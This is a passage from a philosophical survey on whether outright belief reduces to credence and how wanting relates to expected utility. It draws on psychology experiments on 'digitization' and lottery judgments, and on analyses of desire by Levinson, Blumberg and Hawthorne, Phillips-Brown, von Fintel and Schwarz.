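Each experiment recruited about 120 people online. The table covers only those who consistently favoured the same explanation, but the results were similar for everyone who had read the stories carefully. In the first three experiments, people gave no higher an estimate when the less likely explanation "usually" led to bacteria, even after they had put its probability at about a third. (In the third experiment, there was only one species in each explanation.)

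In the fourth experiment, people did take the less likely explanation into account. The correct answer rises by 21 points, from 20% in the first condition to 0.65 × 20% + 0.35 × 80% = 41% in the last, and people's estimates rose by 14. Johnson and colleagues suggest that people could treat the question as a maths problem because they had all the numbers in front of them.

The third experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Changing the word for the more likely explanation raised estimates by only about 5 points, so changing the word for the less likely one should have raised them by only about 3. An effect that small is hard to detect when people's answers vary as widely as these did.

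Johnson (2017) reports a clearer test in *Cognition as Sense-Making*. Sixty-three people read that a foreign leader was considering an increase in public spending, and on average they thought an increase about 83% likely. When the story said that an increase would make US share prices likely to rise, rather than unlikely, their estimate of the chance of a rise went up from 29% to 73%. Saying the same about a *decrease* in spending should therefore have added about 9 points, but it added only 1.5. In another study, 91 people were told that the chances of an increase and a decrease were 70% and 30%, and still ignored the decrease when predicting how much prices would change. They might have been reporting the single most likely outcome instead of an average, but Johnson replies that all of them would have had to read the question that way to produce this result. Johnson and Hill later published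 the share-price studies in *Belief digitization in economic prediction*. People with more investing experience were no less prone to this digitization.

These results probably don't show that people reason from outright beliefs, though a dualist might take them to. Someone who has just said that there is a 35% chance of scuta snails doesn't seem to believe outright that the lake has juga snails. If she did, it would also be strange for her to stop believing it once she learned that "usually" meant 80% of the time. More likely, she imagines that the more probable explanation is true and reports what would follow. The 2020 paper similarly proposes that people digitize because they have trouble simulating what would happen in several hypothetical worlds. Her simplified reasoning wouldn't show that she had a belief either. *Reasoning simplifying attitudes* argues that acceptance and imagination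 can also simplify reasoning.

Another possibility is that people in the snail experiments guess which explanation is right, without believing it, and work out their answer from there. In an example from Quillien's *Experimenting With Guesses* (2025), the favourite in a horse race has only a 40% chance of winning. One can reasonably guess that it will win without believing that it will.

Clarke could say that people believe the more likely explanation while they make their prediction, because they are not taking the other one seriously. But this belief would last only while they answered the question, and it would be hard to distinguish from a guess or a supposition. Johnson also mentions a study by Zhu and Murphy in which people were more likely to consider several categories when the categories were threatening. That fits the idea that people take possibilities more seriously when mistakes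 could do more harm, whether by changing their beliefs or by taking more care with the credences they already have.

### Lottery tickets and statistics

Experiments have shown that the public often doesn't share the intuitions that philosophers start from, as Douven points out in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*. Many philosophers think it obvious, for instance, that you can't know your lottery ticket has lost just because the odds were against it. Smith argues in *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified* that you are not even justified in believing it.

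In five experiments, Turri and Friedman (2014), in *Winners and Losers in the Folk Epistemology of Lotteries*, found that people tended to say a ticket holder didn't know her ticket had lost if she relied on the long odds, but did know if she relied on a news report. These judgments agree with those of philosophers. But *Lottery judgments* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach 2017) reports that about 80% of people in Turri and Friedman's studies accepted that a belief based on the odds was justified. Turri and Friedman found that neither a lack of justification nor the remaining chance of error could explain why people denied knowledge. They suggest that these denials are a stock thing to say about lotteries. If so, the finding is about how people talk, not about a state of mind that they withhold.

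In a later experiment, published in Douven's collection, John Turri compared two ticket holders. One learns that 99% of all tickets lose, and the other learns that her own ticket is 99% likely to lose. People denied that the first knew her ticket would lose but said the second did, although they rated both tickets as 99% likely to lose. So their judgments about knowledge didn't depend only on probability. People may distrust conclusions about a particular case that rest on facts about a whole group.

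This resembles Buchak's contrast between the statistic about phone thieves and the witness who names Jake. But her claim is about what one should *believe*, and most people in the earlier studies thought the odds did justify belief. She could answer that they had the weak sense of "believe" in mind. Asking whether the ticket holder has *concluded* that her ticket lost would be a better test, since Clarke thinks that word refers to a stronger attitude. Even then, people would be judging someone else, so their answers could show which attitudes they distinguish, but not whether their own minds contain two separate states.

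### Do people distinguish kinds of belief?

Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, found that people distinguish kinds of belief when they explain behaviour. Some beliefs have what the paper calls an epistemic role, which concerns the truth, while others have a different role, such as signalling something about oneself to others. In three studies with 1,843 participants, people attributed the two kinds in different circumstances and drew different conclusions about the believer's values and behaviour. The difference remained even when both believers had the same belief and seemed equally certain of it.

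So when people call something a belief, they may have more in mind than how certain the believer is. This is awkward for the view that the ordinary notion of belief is just that of a certain level of confidence. But it does not support dualism about belief and credence, because an epistemic belief and a belief that signals loyalty could both be outright, or could both come in degrees. The paper claims only indirect support for the hypothesis that human minds contain several varieties of belief.

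*Intellectual humility and probabilistic belief* gives the example that people may say outright that bribery is immoral, but say there is an 80% chance that a Democrat will win the next election. People may word these claims differently because one is about morality and the other is about an election, not because outright belief and credence are different kinds of state. The paper's two studies did not find that participants who thought more in probabilities were also more intellectually humble.

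### Holton on probability problems

Holton, who doubts that people have credences at all, also cites a psychological study in which people read that a character had glimpsed an animal that was probably a dog. These readers thought the animal about as likely to chew slippers as did readers who were told it *was* a dog, even though they remembered that it might not be a dog. Holton accepts that people can reason about probabilities when they try. But he argues that they do so with outright beliefs about probabilities, and his main evidence is that many people find problems such as the following very hard.

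Suppose that 1% of women have breast cancer, and that a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 9% of those who don't. How likely is it that a woman with a positive result has cancer? By Bayes' theorem, the answer is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.09

The same information can be given as numbers of women. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of those 10 test positive. Of the other 990, about 89 test positive. So 9 of the 98 women who test positive have cancer, which is again about 9%. Holton cites a survey of experienced doctors in which fewer than one in ten solved a problem of this kind when it was stated in percentages, but about half did when it was stated in numbers of women.

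Holton argues that if the doctors were reasoning with credences, they should find the percentages easier, because the percentages supply the conditional credences that Bayes' theorem requires. Given the numbers of women, the doctors would first have to work out those credences. If they are instead doing arithmetic with what they believe, they should find the numbers of women easier, because they only have to divide 9 by 98.

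This is good evidence about how people solve written problems, and it fits the snail experiment in which people used the less likely explanation once they had all the numbers. But a doctor who reads a percentage may form a belief about it without adjusting her credences, and she may have credences that she can't use in written arithmetic. Holton limits his claim to explicit beliefs and allows that unconscious systems may use probabilities. The eye movements in Chen and colleagues' study may come from such a system.

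Digitization is also awkward for the view that credences *are* beliefs about probability. People who learned that the chances were 65% and 35% repeated these figures almost exactly, so they presumably believed them, but they then made predictions as if they didn't. Like traditional Bayesians, belief-first theorists have to explain why credences had so little effect on what people predicted.

### Evidence that builds up to a commitment

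Weisberg's *Belief in Psyontology* defends dualism partly by appeal to models in which evidence accumulates until a person commits to an answer. For example, someone might judge whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right, when each glimpse points in the true direction 60% of the time. She tracks how many more glimpses have pointed one way than the other, and answers when that lead reaches a fixed boundary. If the boundary is 4, the odds that she is right are (0.6/0.4)⁴, or about 5 to 1, and she needs about 13 glimpses on average. If it is 6, the odds rise to about 11 to 1, but she needs about 25 glimpses.

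The running total comes in degrees, like a credence, while the commitment is all or nothing, like an outright belief. Weisberg concludes that saying someone believes something is not a rough way of describing their credences.

A threshold theorist can reply that the boundary is itself a threshold. With a boundary of 4, the person commits exactly when the probability that she is right reaches 0.84. The dualist answers that reaching the boundary causes the commitment, which then has effects of its own, such as ending the search for evidence. The two accounts differ if she gets more glimpses after she has answered. Suppose these reduce the lead from 4 to 2, and the probability to 0.69. On the threshold view, she should no longer believe her answer, but a separate commitment could survive. Even if it did, a reductionist such as Wedgwood could describe it as a stable disposition to treat the answer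 as certain.

Committing to an answer in such a task may also not amount to believing it. Someone in a hurry might set the boundary at 1 and press a key after one glimpse, knowing that she has a 40% chance of being wrong. She would then be committed only to a response. Some versions of these models also derive people's reports of confidence from the same running total that produces their answers, with lower confidence for slower decisions. A single graded total of evidence may therefore explain both what people answer and how sure they say they are, and the dualist still has to show that a belief remains after the answer is given.

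## How does wanting relate to strength of desire in decision theory?

People talk about desire in two ways, as they do about belief. Someone can want coffee more than tea, and she can also simply want coffee. Decision theory represents the strength of her desires with a utility function, but it has no separate notion of simply wanting something. Frankish draws this parallel between desire and belief in *Partial Belief and Flat-out Belief*, and thinks it is especially hard to explain how a flat-out desire, which has no degree, could help guide rational action. If Sam's credences and utilities already determine whether he should cross the board, it is unclear what simply wanting lunch adds.

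Perhaps saying that someone wants lunch adds nothing to a description of their credences and utilities, because anyone with those credences and utilities thereby wants lunch. Anyone who defends this answer has to say which credences and utilities amount to wanting something.

### From utility to expected value

Decision theory assigns utilities to fully specified outcomes, but most things people want could turn out in several ways. In *The absence of a logic of desire*, Schwarz says he would like to be beaten up and get a billion dollars in compensation, but he doesn't want to be beaten up, since he expects he would get no compensation.

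The expected value of a proposition takes such expectations into account by averaging the utilities of the ways the proposition could be true, weighted by the person's credences given that it is true. Suppose that a beating has a utility of 1,000 with the compensation and −100 without it, and that he thinks one beating in a thousand would lead to compensation. Being beaten up then has an expected value of 0.001 × 1,000 + 0.999 × (−100) = −98.9, however likely he is to be beaten up. Richard Jeffrey also called this quantity "news value", as Schwarz mentions in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, because it measures how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true.

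Dmitry Levinson proposed the simplest analysis, on which someone wants *p* exactly when *p* has a higher expected value for her than not-*p*. Equivalently, *p* has a higher expected value than her situation overall, since the overall expected value is a weighted average of the expected values of *p* and not-*p*.

*Wanting What's Not Best*, by Blumberg and Hawthorne, adapts an example from Levinson in which Sue can insure her million-dollar house for $100. She thinks the chance of a fire is 1 in 1,000, so going without insurance has an expected cost of $1,000. She wants to buy the insurance, as the analysis implies. A rival approach, on which people want whatever is true in all the possible worlds they like best, has trouble with this case because in the worlds Sue likes best, there is no fire and she has kept her $100.

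### Two guests

Suppose Bill is going to a party, and the host has also invited Ann and Carol. The two tell wonderful stories together, but each is a bore without the other. Bill values both coming at 30, only Ann or only Carol coming at −20, and neither coming at 0. He thinks the four outcomes are equally likely.

| Proposition | Expected value if true | Expected value if false | Does Bill want it? |
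|---|---|---|---|
| Ann comes | (30 − 20)/2 = 5 | (−20 + 0)/2 = −10 | Yes |
| Carol comes | (30 − 20)/2 = 5 | (−20 + 0)/2 = −10 | Yes |
| At least one of them comes | (30 − 20 − 20)/3 ≈ −3.3 | 0 | No |

Blumberg and Hawthorne use a similar case with different numbers to argue against analyses that compare the expected value of *p* with a threshold. They note that it also counts against Levinson's analysis. They defend a principle they call Weakening: if someone wants *p* and wants *q*, then she wants *p or q*. They know of no counterexamples in the literature, and they think it would be incoherent to say that Bill wants Ann to come and wants Carol to come, but doesn't want Ann or Carol to come.

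The analysis violates Weakening because the one good outcome, in which both women come, is included both in the cases in which Ann comes and in those in which Carol comes. It makes up half of each, but only a third of the cases in which at least one comes. If *p* and *q* could not both be true, the value of "*p* or *q*" would lie between the values of *p* and *q*, and Weakening would hold.

In *Blumberg and Hawthorne on weakening desire*, Schwarz answers with a counterexample to the principle. Two lotteries each have a single prize of $1 million. The small one has 10,000 tickets and the large one has a million. Someone gives you a ticket, but you don't know which lottery it is for. You want it to be for the small lottery, where a ticket is worth $100 on average, and not for the large one, where the average is $1.

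Suppose someone is about to reveal whether your ticket is either the winning ticket in the large lottery or the lowest-numbered losing ticket in that lottery. You would want the answer to be yes, because you would then have an even chance of a million dollars. The same is true for each of the 999,999 pairs made up of the winning ticket and a losing one. Your ticket belongs to at least one of these pairs exactly when it is for the large lottery. Repeated use of Weakening therefore implies that you want it to be for the large lottery, but you don't.

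Each use of Weakening makes the good outcome a smaller part of what you supposedly want. Being in one of the first *n* pairs is worth $1,000,000/(*n* + 1). If you think your ticket is equally likely to be for either lottery, it is worth $50.50 overall. On Levinson's analysis, you therefore stop wanting to be in one of the first *n* pairs when *n* is about 19,800. The preface paradox has a similar structure, since each added claim makes the conjunction slightly less likely.

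Schwarz expects Blumberg and Hawthorne to reply that the context changes between talk of a pair and talk of the large lottery. He says this "isn't crazy", but he thinks the principle is no longer obvious enough to use against expected-value analyses. I find both cases convincing. Like the closure of belief under conjunction, Weakening sounds undeniable when applied once, but that is weak evidence that it holds without exception.

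Schwarz's earlier post also describes a party where the pattern is reversed. The host assigns value 1 to only Fred coming, 1 to only Anna coming and −3 to both coming, with credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 respectively. The value of Fred's coming is then (0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 3)/0.6 ≈ −0.33, and the value of Anna's coming is the same, but the value of at least one of them coming is 0.2. If wanting something means assigning it a positive value, the host wants at least one of them to come but doesn't want Fred to come and doesn't want Anna to come. Schwarz concludes that few logical rules govern rational desire, because the value of a complex proposition depends on credences as well as on the values of its parts.

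### Wanting the best, or what is good enough

In *Desiderative Lockeanism*, Phillips-Brown defines the "Desiderative Lockean Thesis" as the claim that there are necessary and sufficient decision-theoretic conditions for when it is true to say that someone wants something. Despite its name, this thesis is the counterpart of the threshold view of belief, not of the Lockean thesis as a norm. He thinks that without such conditions we would have two competing systems for explaining the same actions.

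He divides analyses of this kind into two groups. In the first, people want what is *best*, meaning what they prefer to certain alternatives. Levinson's analysis is in this group, with not-*p* as the only alternative. In the second, people want what is *good enough*, meaning anything whose expected value meets a threshold.

Phillips-Brown (2021), in *What does decision theory have to do with wanting?*, argues that a person can want something that isn't the best option. If pizza and ramen both sound good tonight, you can want to go to the ramen shop and want to go to the pizzeria even more. Someone who holds that we want only what is best might reply that ramen is best in one respect, such as being brothy, and pizza in another. To rule out this reply, he describes a draw in which most tickets are worthless, a red one is worth $50 and a blue one is worth $100. He says that you want to get the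 red ticket and also the blue one, though they are good in only one respect, money.

The ticket example is consistent with Levinson's analysis. If there are ten tickets, getting the red one is worth $50 and not getting it is worth only about $11, so on his analysis you want it. But Blumberg and Hawthorne point out that someone can truly say she wants everything on a menu. Levinson can't allow this, because not every dish can be better than she expects her dinner to be.

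Phillips-Brown also argues that you don't necessarily want the best option. Suppose a kidnapper will have two people killed unless you shoot one of them. You prefer shooting one to letting both die, but you don't want to do either. Similarly, a deeply depressed person may prefer some things to others but want nothing. Blumberg and Hawthorne are less sure about the depressed person, since it is odd to say that you prefer spaghetti most of all but don't want it.

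The threshold has to change with context. If a friend who is driving you to dinner asks which way to turn, and you prefer pizza, it is no longer true that you want to go to the ramen shop. If you are a gourmet comparing both places with restaurants in New York, you can truly say that you don't want to go to either. Your preferences are the same throughout. According to Phillips-Brown, what counts as good enough depends on what the speakers are trying to communicate, such as an instruction to the driver or a complaint about the local food. He adds that the common view that "want" has exactly two senses can't account for all three patterns of truth and falsity.

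A credence of 0.95 is close to certainty for everyone, but utilities have no maximum and no fixed zero, because only the relative distances between them matter. A threshold for wanting, unlike one for belief, therefore has to be set relative to something else, such as an evening at home or the best available option. The certainty view of belief also has no obvious counterpart for wanting, since no utility corresponds to credence 1.

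Good-enough accounts allow desires to conflict in ways that would be irrational for beliefs. A mother can want her daughter to take over the family business and also want her not to, if both outcomes are good enough. Someone can also want to clean with bleach and want to clean with ammonia without wanting to use both together, which would produce deadly fumes.

### Being ok with something

von Fintel (2021), in *How weak is your want?*, rejects the judgment about the red ticket. If someone told him that they wanted it, he would answer, "Why do you want the red ticket? The blue ticket is worth more!" He thinks such a person is *ok with* the red ticket, which is different from wanting it. Robert Pasternak, whom Phillips-Brown thanks for helping to construct the example, agrees with von Fintel.

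His best evidence comes from a case of indifference. You ask a passenger whether to turn left or right around a town centre, and she doesn't mind. She can say, "I'm ok with going left. I'm ok with going right. Your choice." If she says "I want to" instead of "I'm ok with", she sounds confused. A good-enough account seems to make both "I want to" sentences true. Phillips-Brown could answer that only the most preferred option is good enough when a driver asks for directions. But left and right are tied for best here, and he leaves ties for later work.

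However, von Fintel is sympathetic to the claim that even the best option may not be good enough to count as wanted, and wonders whether wanting something might require it to be the best option and also to exceed some minimum. That would fit the cases of the passenger and the kidnapping, and his own judgment about the tickets. It would not fit the diner who wants everything on the menu, unless she is only saying that she would be happy with any of it. Competent speakers disagree about how weak "want" is, as they do about the ordinary word "believe".

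### Alternatives and dominance

In *Desire*, Blumberg and Hawthorne (2022) start from a different puzzle. Bill's reckless brother has bet the family fortune on three coin tosses. If all three coins land heads, the fortune doubles. If the first lands heads and at least one of the others lands tails, the family loses everything. If the first lands tails, nothing happens. One can truly say that Bill wants all three coins to land heads, and also that he wants the first to land tails, but it sounds incoherent to say both together.

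Levinson's analysis can't explain this. If doubling the fortune is worth 1,000 and losing it −1,000, getting three heads has an expected value of 1,000, and not getting three heads has one of about −429. Tails on the first coin has an expected value of 0, and heads has one of −500. So on this analysis Bill wants both, and the combined sentence should be true.

Blumberg and Hawthorne propose that we evaluate a report of desire relative to a set of incompatible alternatives, which the context supplies and which the person ranks, perhaps by expected value. Someone wants *p* if all her top-ranked alternatives guarantee *p*. They add two conditions that must hold for the report to be true or false at all:

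- *Representation.* Every alternative guarantees either *p* or not-*p*.
- *Conditional dominance.* If a top-ranked alternative guarantees *p*, then every alternative that guarantees *p* ranks above every alternative that guarantees not-*p*.

| Alternatives, from best to worst | Bill wants three heads | Bill wants the first coin to land tails | Bill wants the first coin to land heads |
|---|---|---|---|
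| First coin tails (0); first coin heads (−500) | Fails representation | True | False |
| Three heads (1,000); first coin tails (0); first coin heads but not all three (−1,000) | True | False | Fails dominance |

No row makes the first two reports true together, which explains why combining them sounds bad. Dominance explains why it never sounds right to say that Bill wants the first coin to land heads, even though his favorite result requires it. Under the same condition, "I want to go left" is neither true nor false for von Fintel's passenger, because left and right are tied.

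On this account, people still want only what is best, so it can't be true that you want the red ticket when the blue one is among the alternatives. To allow for such desires, Blumberg and Hawthorne keep the representation condition in *Wanting What's Not Best* but say that someone wants *p* if at least one *good* alternative guarantees *p*. An alternative might count as good if its expected value is above a threshold. Weakening now holds, because anything that guarantees *p* also guarantees "*p* or *q*".

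The two versions give different results for Bill's party if the alternatives are the four possible outcomes and the only good one is that both women come. On the later version, Bill wants Ann to come, Carol to come and at least one of them to come. On the version with dominance, it is neither true nor false that he wants Ann to come, because Ann's coming alone is worse than neither woman coming. To make it true, we would have to replace the four outcomes with just "Ann comes" and "Ann doesn't come".

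### How much the alternatives explain

Suppose you have won a trip to Paris, Berlin or Rio, and like Paris best. Blumberg and Hawthorne hold that you want to go to Europe, and that this stays true if Berlin becomes less attractive or more likely. In Schwarz's more extreme version, enemies in Berlin will kill you if you go there, and a coin toss will send you to Rio on heads, Berlin on tails and Paris if the coin lands on its edge. You would be devastated to learn that you were going to Europe, and Schwarz thinks it is clearly false that you want to go there.

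Blumberg and Hawthorne could agree with him by taking the alternatives to be just "Europe" and "Rio". Phillips-Brown now has a similar account and applies it to a case of this kind. Andres slightly prefers a PhD in anthropology to a law degree, and would hate a PhD in microbiology. His father will let him choose between law school and a PhD, but will pick the subject of the PhD, almost certainly microbiology. Andres can truly tell his father that he wants to go to law school and not do a PhD. He can also truly tell a friend who hopes to study philosophy that he wants to do a PhD too, in anthropology. In the first conversation the alternatives are law school and a PhD, and in the second each subject is a separate alternative.

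On this newer account, someone wants *p* if one of the relevant *ways* for *p* to be true is good enough, whatever the expected value of *p*. The account supports Weakening and a restricted form of closure. If *p* entails *q*, someone who wants *p* also wants *q*, provided that both desire reports are true or false in the same context. This explains why "I want spaghetti, but I don't want pasta" sounds absurd even from someone who hates the only other pasta dish on the menu. But wanting to die peacefully doesn't seem to imply wanting to die. Phillips-Brown explains such cases by a change of context. We take it for granted that Pete will die when we say that he wants to die peacefully, but not when we ask whether he wants to die.

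Blumberg and Hawthorne admit that they can't yet say in general how a context selects the alternatives, and point out that rival theories face a similar question. Without an answer, one can explain almost any judgment by choosing alternatives to fit it. Andres's case is persuasive because his father offers him exactly two options, so we know what the alternatives are before we ask what he wants. In Schwarz's lottery, we have no comparable way to tell when the alternatives change.

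### Desire, preference and reports

All of these analyses use a person's preferences to say what she wants, but it doesn't follow that preference is the more basic state. Schulz (2015), in *Preferences vs. Desires*, asks whether the states that motivate us are fundamentally desires for single things or comparisons between things. He argues that neither the structure of rational choice theory nor computational efficiency can settle this. He leans towards preference, because it makes some observed patterns in people's decisions easier to explain. Fanciullo (2025), in *Preference as Desire*, defends the opposite view, that to prefer one thing to another is to desire it more. Comparativists and their critics disagree about confidence in much the same way.

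Their question is about states of mind, whereas the dispute over the red ticket is mainly about the word "wants". Von Fintel and Phillips-Brown can agree on exactly how much the ticket holder values $50 and $100 and how likely she thinks each is, and still disagree about whether she "wants" the red ticket. Blumberg (2022), in *On preferring*, likewise analyzes desire reports in terms of the meaning of sentences about preference, which doesn't show that desires themselves consist in preferences. Reports can also mislead about the desires behind them. According to *How verbal reports of desire may mislead*, one can truthfully say that someone doesn't want to go to the dentist even though she has some desire to go, because the sentence may convey only that she wants *not* to go.

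Phillips-Brown accepts that whether it is true to say a person wants something depends partly on the people describing her. If so, the yes-or-no word "want" is not evidence of a yes-or-no state, since credences, utilities and a context are enough to make the reports true. (Schwarz draws a similar conclusion about belief.) But these accounts don't show that there are no flat-out desires. A defender of flat-out desires could say that they fix a person's goals, so that she doesn't have to keep reweighing every option. The defender would then have to explain how a flat-out desire differs from an intention, which already does this.

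## Is the question of reduction itself confused?

By comparing belief with desire, Schwarz argues that philosophers who ask whether outright belief reduces to credence, or credence to outright belief, are confused. His argument has five steps:

1. Every desire has a strength, which a utility function represents.
2. So there are no ungraded desires, only an ungraded word, "desire", and the concept that goes with it.
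3. So it makes no sense to ask whether graded desires reduce to ungraded ones. One can only ask how reports of desire relate to utilities.
4. Beliefs also vary in strength.
5. So nobody should assume that there are ungraded beliefs. One can still ask how reports of belief relate to credences.

In *Beliefs, degrees of belief, and earthquakes* (2016), Schwarz had already compared beliefs to earthquakes. Every earthquake has a magnitude, although the scale is partly a matter of convention. It would be silly for a geologist to conclude from the word "earthquake" that there are ungraded earthquakes as well as graded ones, and then to ask how the two are related. Schwarz says it is for linguists to study which tremors people call earthquakes, and whether that depends on damage as well as magnitude. At the time, he believed that he worked for the University of Edinburgh and that David Cameron would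 resign in October, and the first belief was stronger. If someone asks how strong a belief is, he thinks it would be bizarre to reply that it has no strength.

### All or nothing, but still strong or weak

A person either has an outright belief or lacks it, but the belief could still be strong or weak. In an exchange with Staffel, Clarke points out that some marriages are stronger than others, though a couple is either married or not.

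Clarke uses this comparison to support a point from Moon's *Beliefs Do Not Come in Degrees* (2017). Moon accepts that people believe some things more firmly or confidently than others, but he thinks firmness and confidence are properties of a belief, not amounts of it. You can see a panda more or less clearly, but the seeing itself doesn't come in degrees. Similarly, a deer's mass comes in degrees, but the deer does not.

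By this standard earthquakes don't come in degrees either, since no earthquake is more of an earthquake than another. Schwarz can accept Moon's conclusion, because he needs only the claim that every belief has a strength. The problem is what he infers from that claim. Every deer has a mass, but a biologist who asks what makes an animal a deer is not confused, and isn't just asking about the word "deer". If beliefs have strengths in the way deer have masses, there is still a real question about what belief is.

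Beliefs also differ from earthquakes, because a weak earthquake is still an earthquake, whereas a credence of 0.1 in rain is not a weak belief that it will rain. Desire looks more like earthquakes, since someone who weakly wants a beer does want one. Schwarz could reply that a utility function also assigns numbers to things a person doesn't want at all, such as being beaten up. That makes desire and belief more alike, but then neither utility nor credence is simply the strength of an attitude the person has. Something has to determine which of the propositions that are assigned numbers she wants or believes.

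### Do beliefs come in degrees?

Moon has two further arguments that they don't. One is based on grammar. People can have much or little hope, fear, doubt, confidence or desire that a plan will work, but "I have little belief that she is the one" makes no sense. If Moon is right, belief differs from desire in the very way that Schwarz needs them to be alike. The evidence is weak, however, because people disagree about which sentences sound natural. Sturgeon finds it natural to say that John believes something more than Jane does, while P. M. S. Hacker used almost the same sentence as an example of something one can't say. Moon admits that his argument won't persuade people who share Sturgeon's intuition.

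In his other argument, Moon proposes that a property comes in degrees if two things could both have it and one could have more of it. He rejects the simpler test that a property doesn't come in degrees if things either have it or lack it, because an object either has mass or lacks it, and mass does come in degrees. By his test, having money comes in degrees but being a millionaire doesn't, because someone with $1,000,010 is not more of a millionaire than someone with $1,000,005. Moon generalises this into what he calls the Anti-Threshold Condition, which says that a property that covers only part of the range of a graded property does not itself come in degrees. On the threshold view, belief covers only the upper part of the range of confidence, so it doesn't come in degrees. The whole range of confidence can't be the degrees of belief either, because people can be slightly confident of something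 without believing it.

Clarke thinks the condition is false, because being parched covers only the upper part of the range of thirst, yet one person can be more parched than another. Moon supports it by observing that "Billy is taller than Sandy" doesn't imply that either of them is tall, so the sentence compares heights, not amounts of tallness. Clarke answers that other adjectives behave differently. If the floor is wetter than the countertop, the floor is wet. Moon could insist that people who compare two parched travellers are really comparing their thirst, but Clarke sees no reason we must say so.

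Deciding whether belief comes in degrees would not settle whether it reduces to credence. A threshold theorist can agree with Moon that belief is all or nothing and still hold that it consists in being confident enough.

Clarke thinks Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti introduced credence as a generalisation of belief. He imagines a country, Freedonia, that reforms its marriage law so that couples can have any degree of "matrimony" and share their income in proportion to it. Traditional marriage becomes the highest degree. He thinks outright belief is likewise a special case of something that comes in degrees.

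Ramsey described the degree of a belief as, roughly, how far a person is prepared to act on it. But defining a term doesn't create a state of mind in the way that passing a law can create an institution. It takes further argument to show that people have a single state that fits Ramsey's description, and that it is the state they ordinarily call belief.

### Which kind of strength?

There is good reason to think beliefs vary in strength. A reviewer of Frankish's *Mind and Supermind* reports that a conscious belief can weaken as contrary evidence comes in and recover when one thinks of a rebuttal. But "strength" can mean several things.

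One of them is firmness, which for Moon is how hard it would be to get someone to give up a belief. He describes a man who reads, in a text he considers infallible, that it will rain on 1 January 3000. The man is only moderately confident, because he may have misread the text. Then an angel tells him in a vision that all further evidence will be misleading. For the rest of his life almost nothing could change his mind, but he never becomes more than moderately confident.

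Another is willingness to rely on a proposition. Williamson holds that believing something outright involves being disposed to use it as a premise when deciding what to do. This disposition comes in degrees, since a person may rely on something only when little is at stake. But the strength of the disposition need not match her credence. Williamson's character Lottie has one of the 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery. Her credence that it will lose is 0.9999, and she bets accordingly. But she always reasons from the premise that the *chance* of losing is 0.9999, never from the premise that she will lose, so if her ticket wins, she wasn't mistaken about anything. She has a very high credence that she will lose but isn't willing to rely on that proposition at all.

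Schwarz recognises that belief may have several dimensions of strength, though he expects them to be highly correlated. Even if they are, his conclusion that there is no state of belief besides credence follows only if the strength of a belief *is* the person's credence and nothing else distinguishes believers from non-believers. That claim is very close to the credence-first view. Schwarz would deny that he is reducing belief to anything, since he thinks there is only one state, but a threshold theorist also thinks there is only one state. They disagree about whether "belief is high credence" describes the mind or the word "belief".

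A belief-first theorist could turn the argument around by saying that every opinion about the likelihood of rain has the content that rain is likely to some degree. On this view, there are no graded attitudes, only a graded way of talking about outright beliefs, so it is confused to ask how credence and outright belief are related. Schwarz has separate objections to the view that credences are beliefs about probability, but without them this argument is no worse than his own.

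Philosophers also disagree about desire. *Partial Belief and Flat-out Belief* treats the existence of flat-out desires as an open question. In *Attitudinal strength as distance to withholding*, Forcehimes (2022) accepts that belief and desire are parallel, but argues that we should model the relation between belief and degree of belief on whatever relation holds between desire and degree of desire. If so, the parallel helps us answer the question of reduction rather than giving us a reason to drop it.

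### The rival analogy with intention

Richard Holton compares belief to intention. McGinn, in *Degrees of Intention*, observes that intending something seems to be all or nothing, unlike pain or pleasure. Yet the desires behind an intention vary in strength. Suppose Ruth and Omar each want to see a film tonight exactly as much as they want to go to a concert. Ruth has decided on the film, but Omar hasn't decided. Their desires are equally strong, but only Ruth intends to see the film, so she buys a ticket and stops comparing the two options. According to a review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, the dominant view is now Michael Bratman's, on which intentions are distinct states that do not reduce to beliefs and desires.

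Holton explains what intentions are for by describing two families. One agrees each morning who will collect the children and sticks to the plan. The other rearranges everything by phone throughout the day. The second family is more flexible, but its members can rarely tell anyone for certain when they will be free, and they lose track of what they are supposed to be doing. Holton thinks that outright belief settles what is the case in much the way intention settles what to do, and that it saves people from keeping every possibility in mind.

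To be useful in this way, a belief has to be stable. Holton therefore holds that it should take more to reopen a question than it took to settle it. He doesn't think people have credences, but a dualist who does can use this idea. Suppose one juror concludes the defendant is guilty when her credence reaches 0.95, and won't reconsider unless it drops below 0.85. Another juror has the same standards, but his credence is 0.9 and has never been higher. If new evidence lowers hers to 0.9, the two jurors have the same credence, but she believes the defendant is guilty and he does not. Her belief then depends on her past as well as on her present credence.

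Intention also tests Schwarz's argument. Intentions can be more or less firm, and Holton describes resolutions as intentions backed by a further intention not to give in to temptation. This variation in strength does not show that there is no real question about how intentions relate to desires. If Schwarz replies that firmness is the wrong kind of strength, he needs a reason to think that the strength of a belief is the right kind.

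The comparison between intention and belief is limited, because Ruth can pick the film even though she wants both options equally, whereas someone with equally good evidence for two answers can't reasonably pick one and believe it. Holton agrees that belief is not voluntary. He thinks practical needs explain why people have outright beliefs at all, not why someone comes to believe a particular thing. Schwarz could also say that the first juror differs from the second only in having decided to stop deliberating, which is itself an intention. So an all-or-nothing state can depend on graded ones, as intention does, but further argument is needed to show that belief is such a state.

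### A role instead of a missing strength

Dualists usually identify outright belief by its role. Staffel distinguishes between treating something as true and treating it as more or less likely. When her partner promises to bring home Indian food, she treats it as true that they will have it for dinner, and plans an extra hour of writing instead of shopping or cooking. She isn't certain, because the restaurant might be closed or the car might break down. Staffel argues that nobody can treat the same thing both as true and as uncertain in one piece of reasoning, and concludes that two different states are involved. She doesn't mind whether people call the first state "belief" or "full belief", and she accepts that it can be more or less firm.

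Staffel's argument is a good answer to the charge of confusion, since she doesn't infer that a mental state exists from the fact that we have a word for it. It is less clear that she has found two *kinds* of state. Nobody can have credences of 1 and 0.9 in the same proposition at the same time, but both are credences, so two states can be incompatible without differing in kind. A defender of the certainty view will say that treating something as true is the top end of the credence scale.

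Schwarz accepts that computing probabilities is hard and that limited creatures need some shortcut. But he doubts that the best shortcut involves ungraded beliefs, and he prefers to give outright belief a different role.

### Belief as readiness to assent

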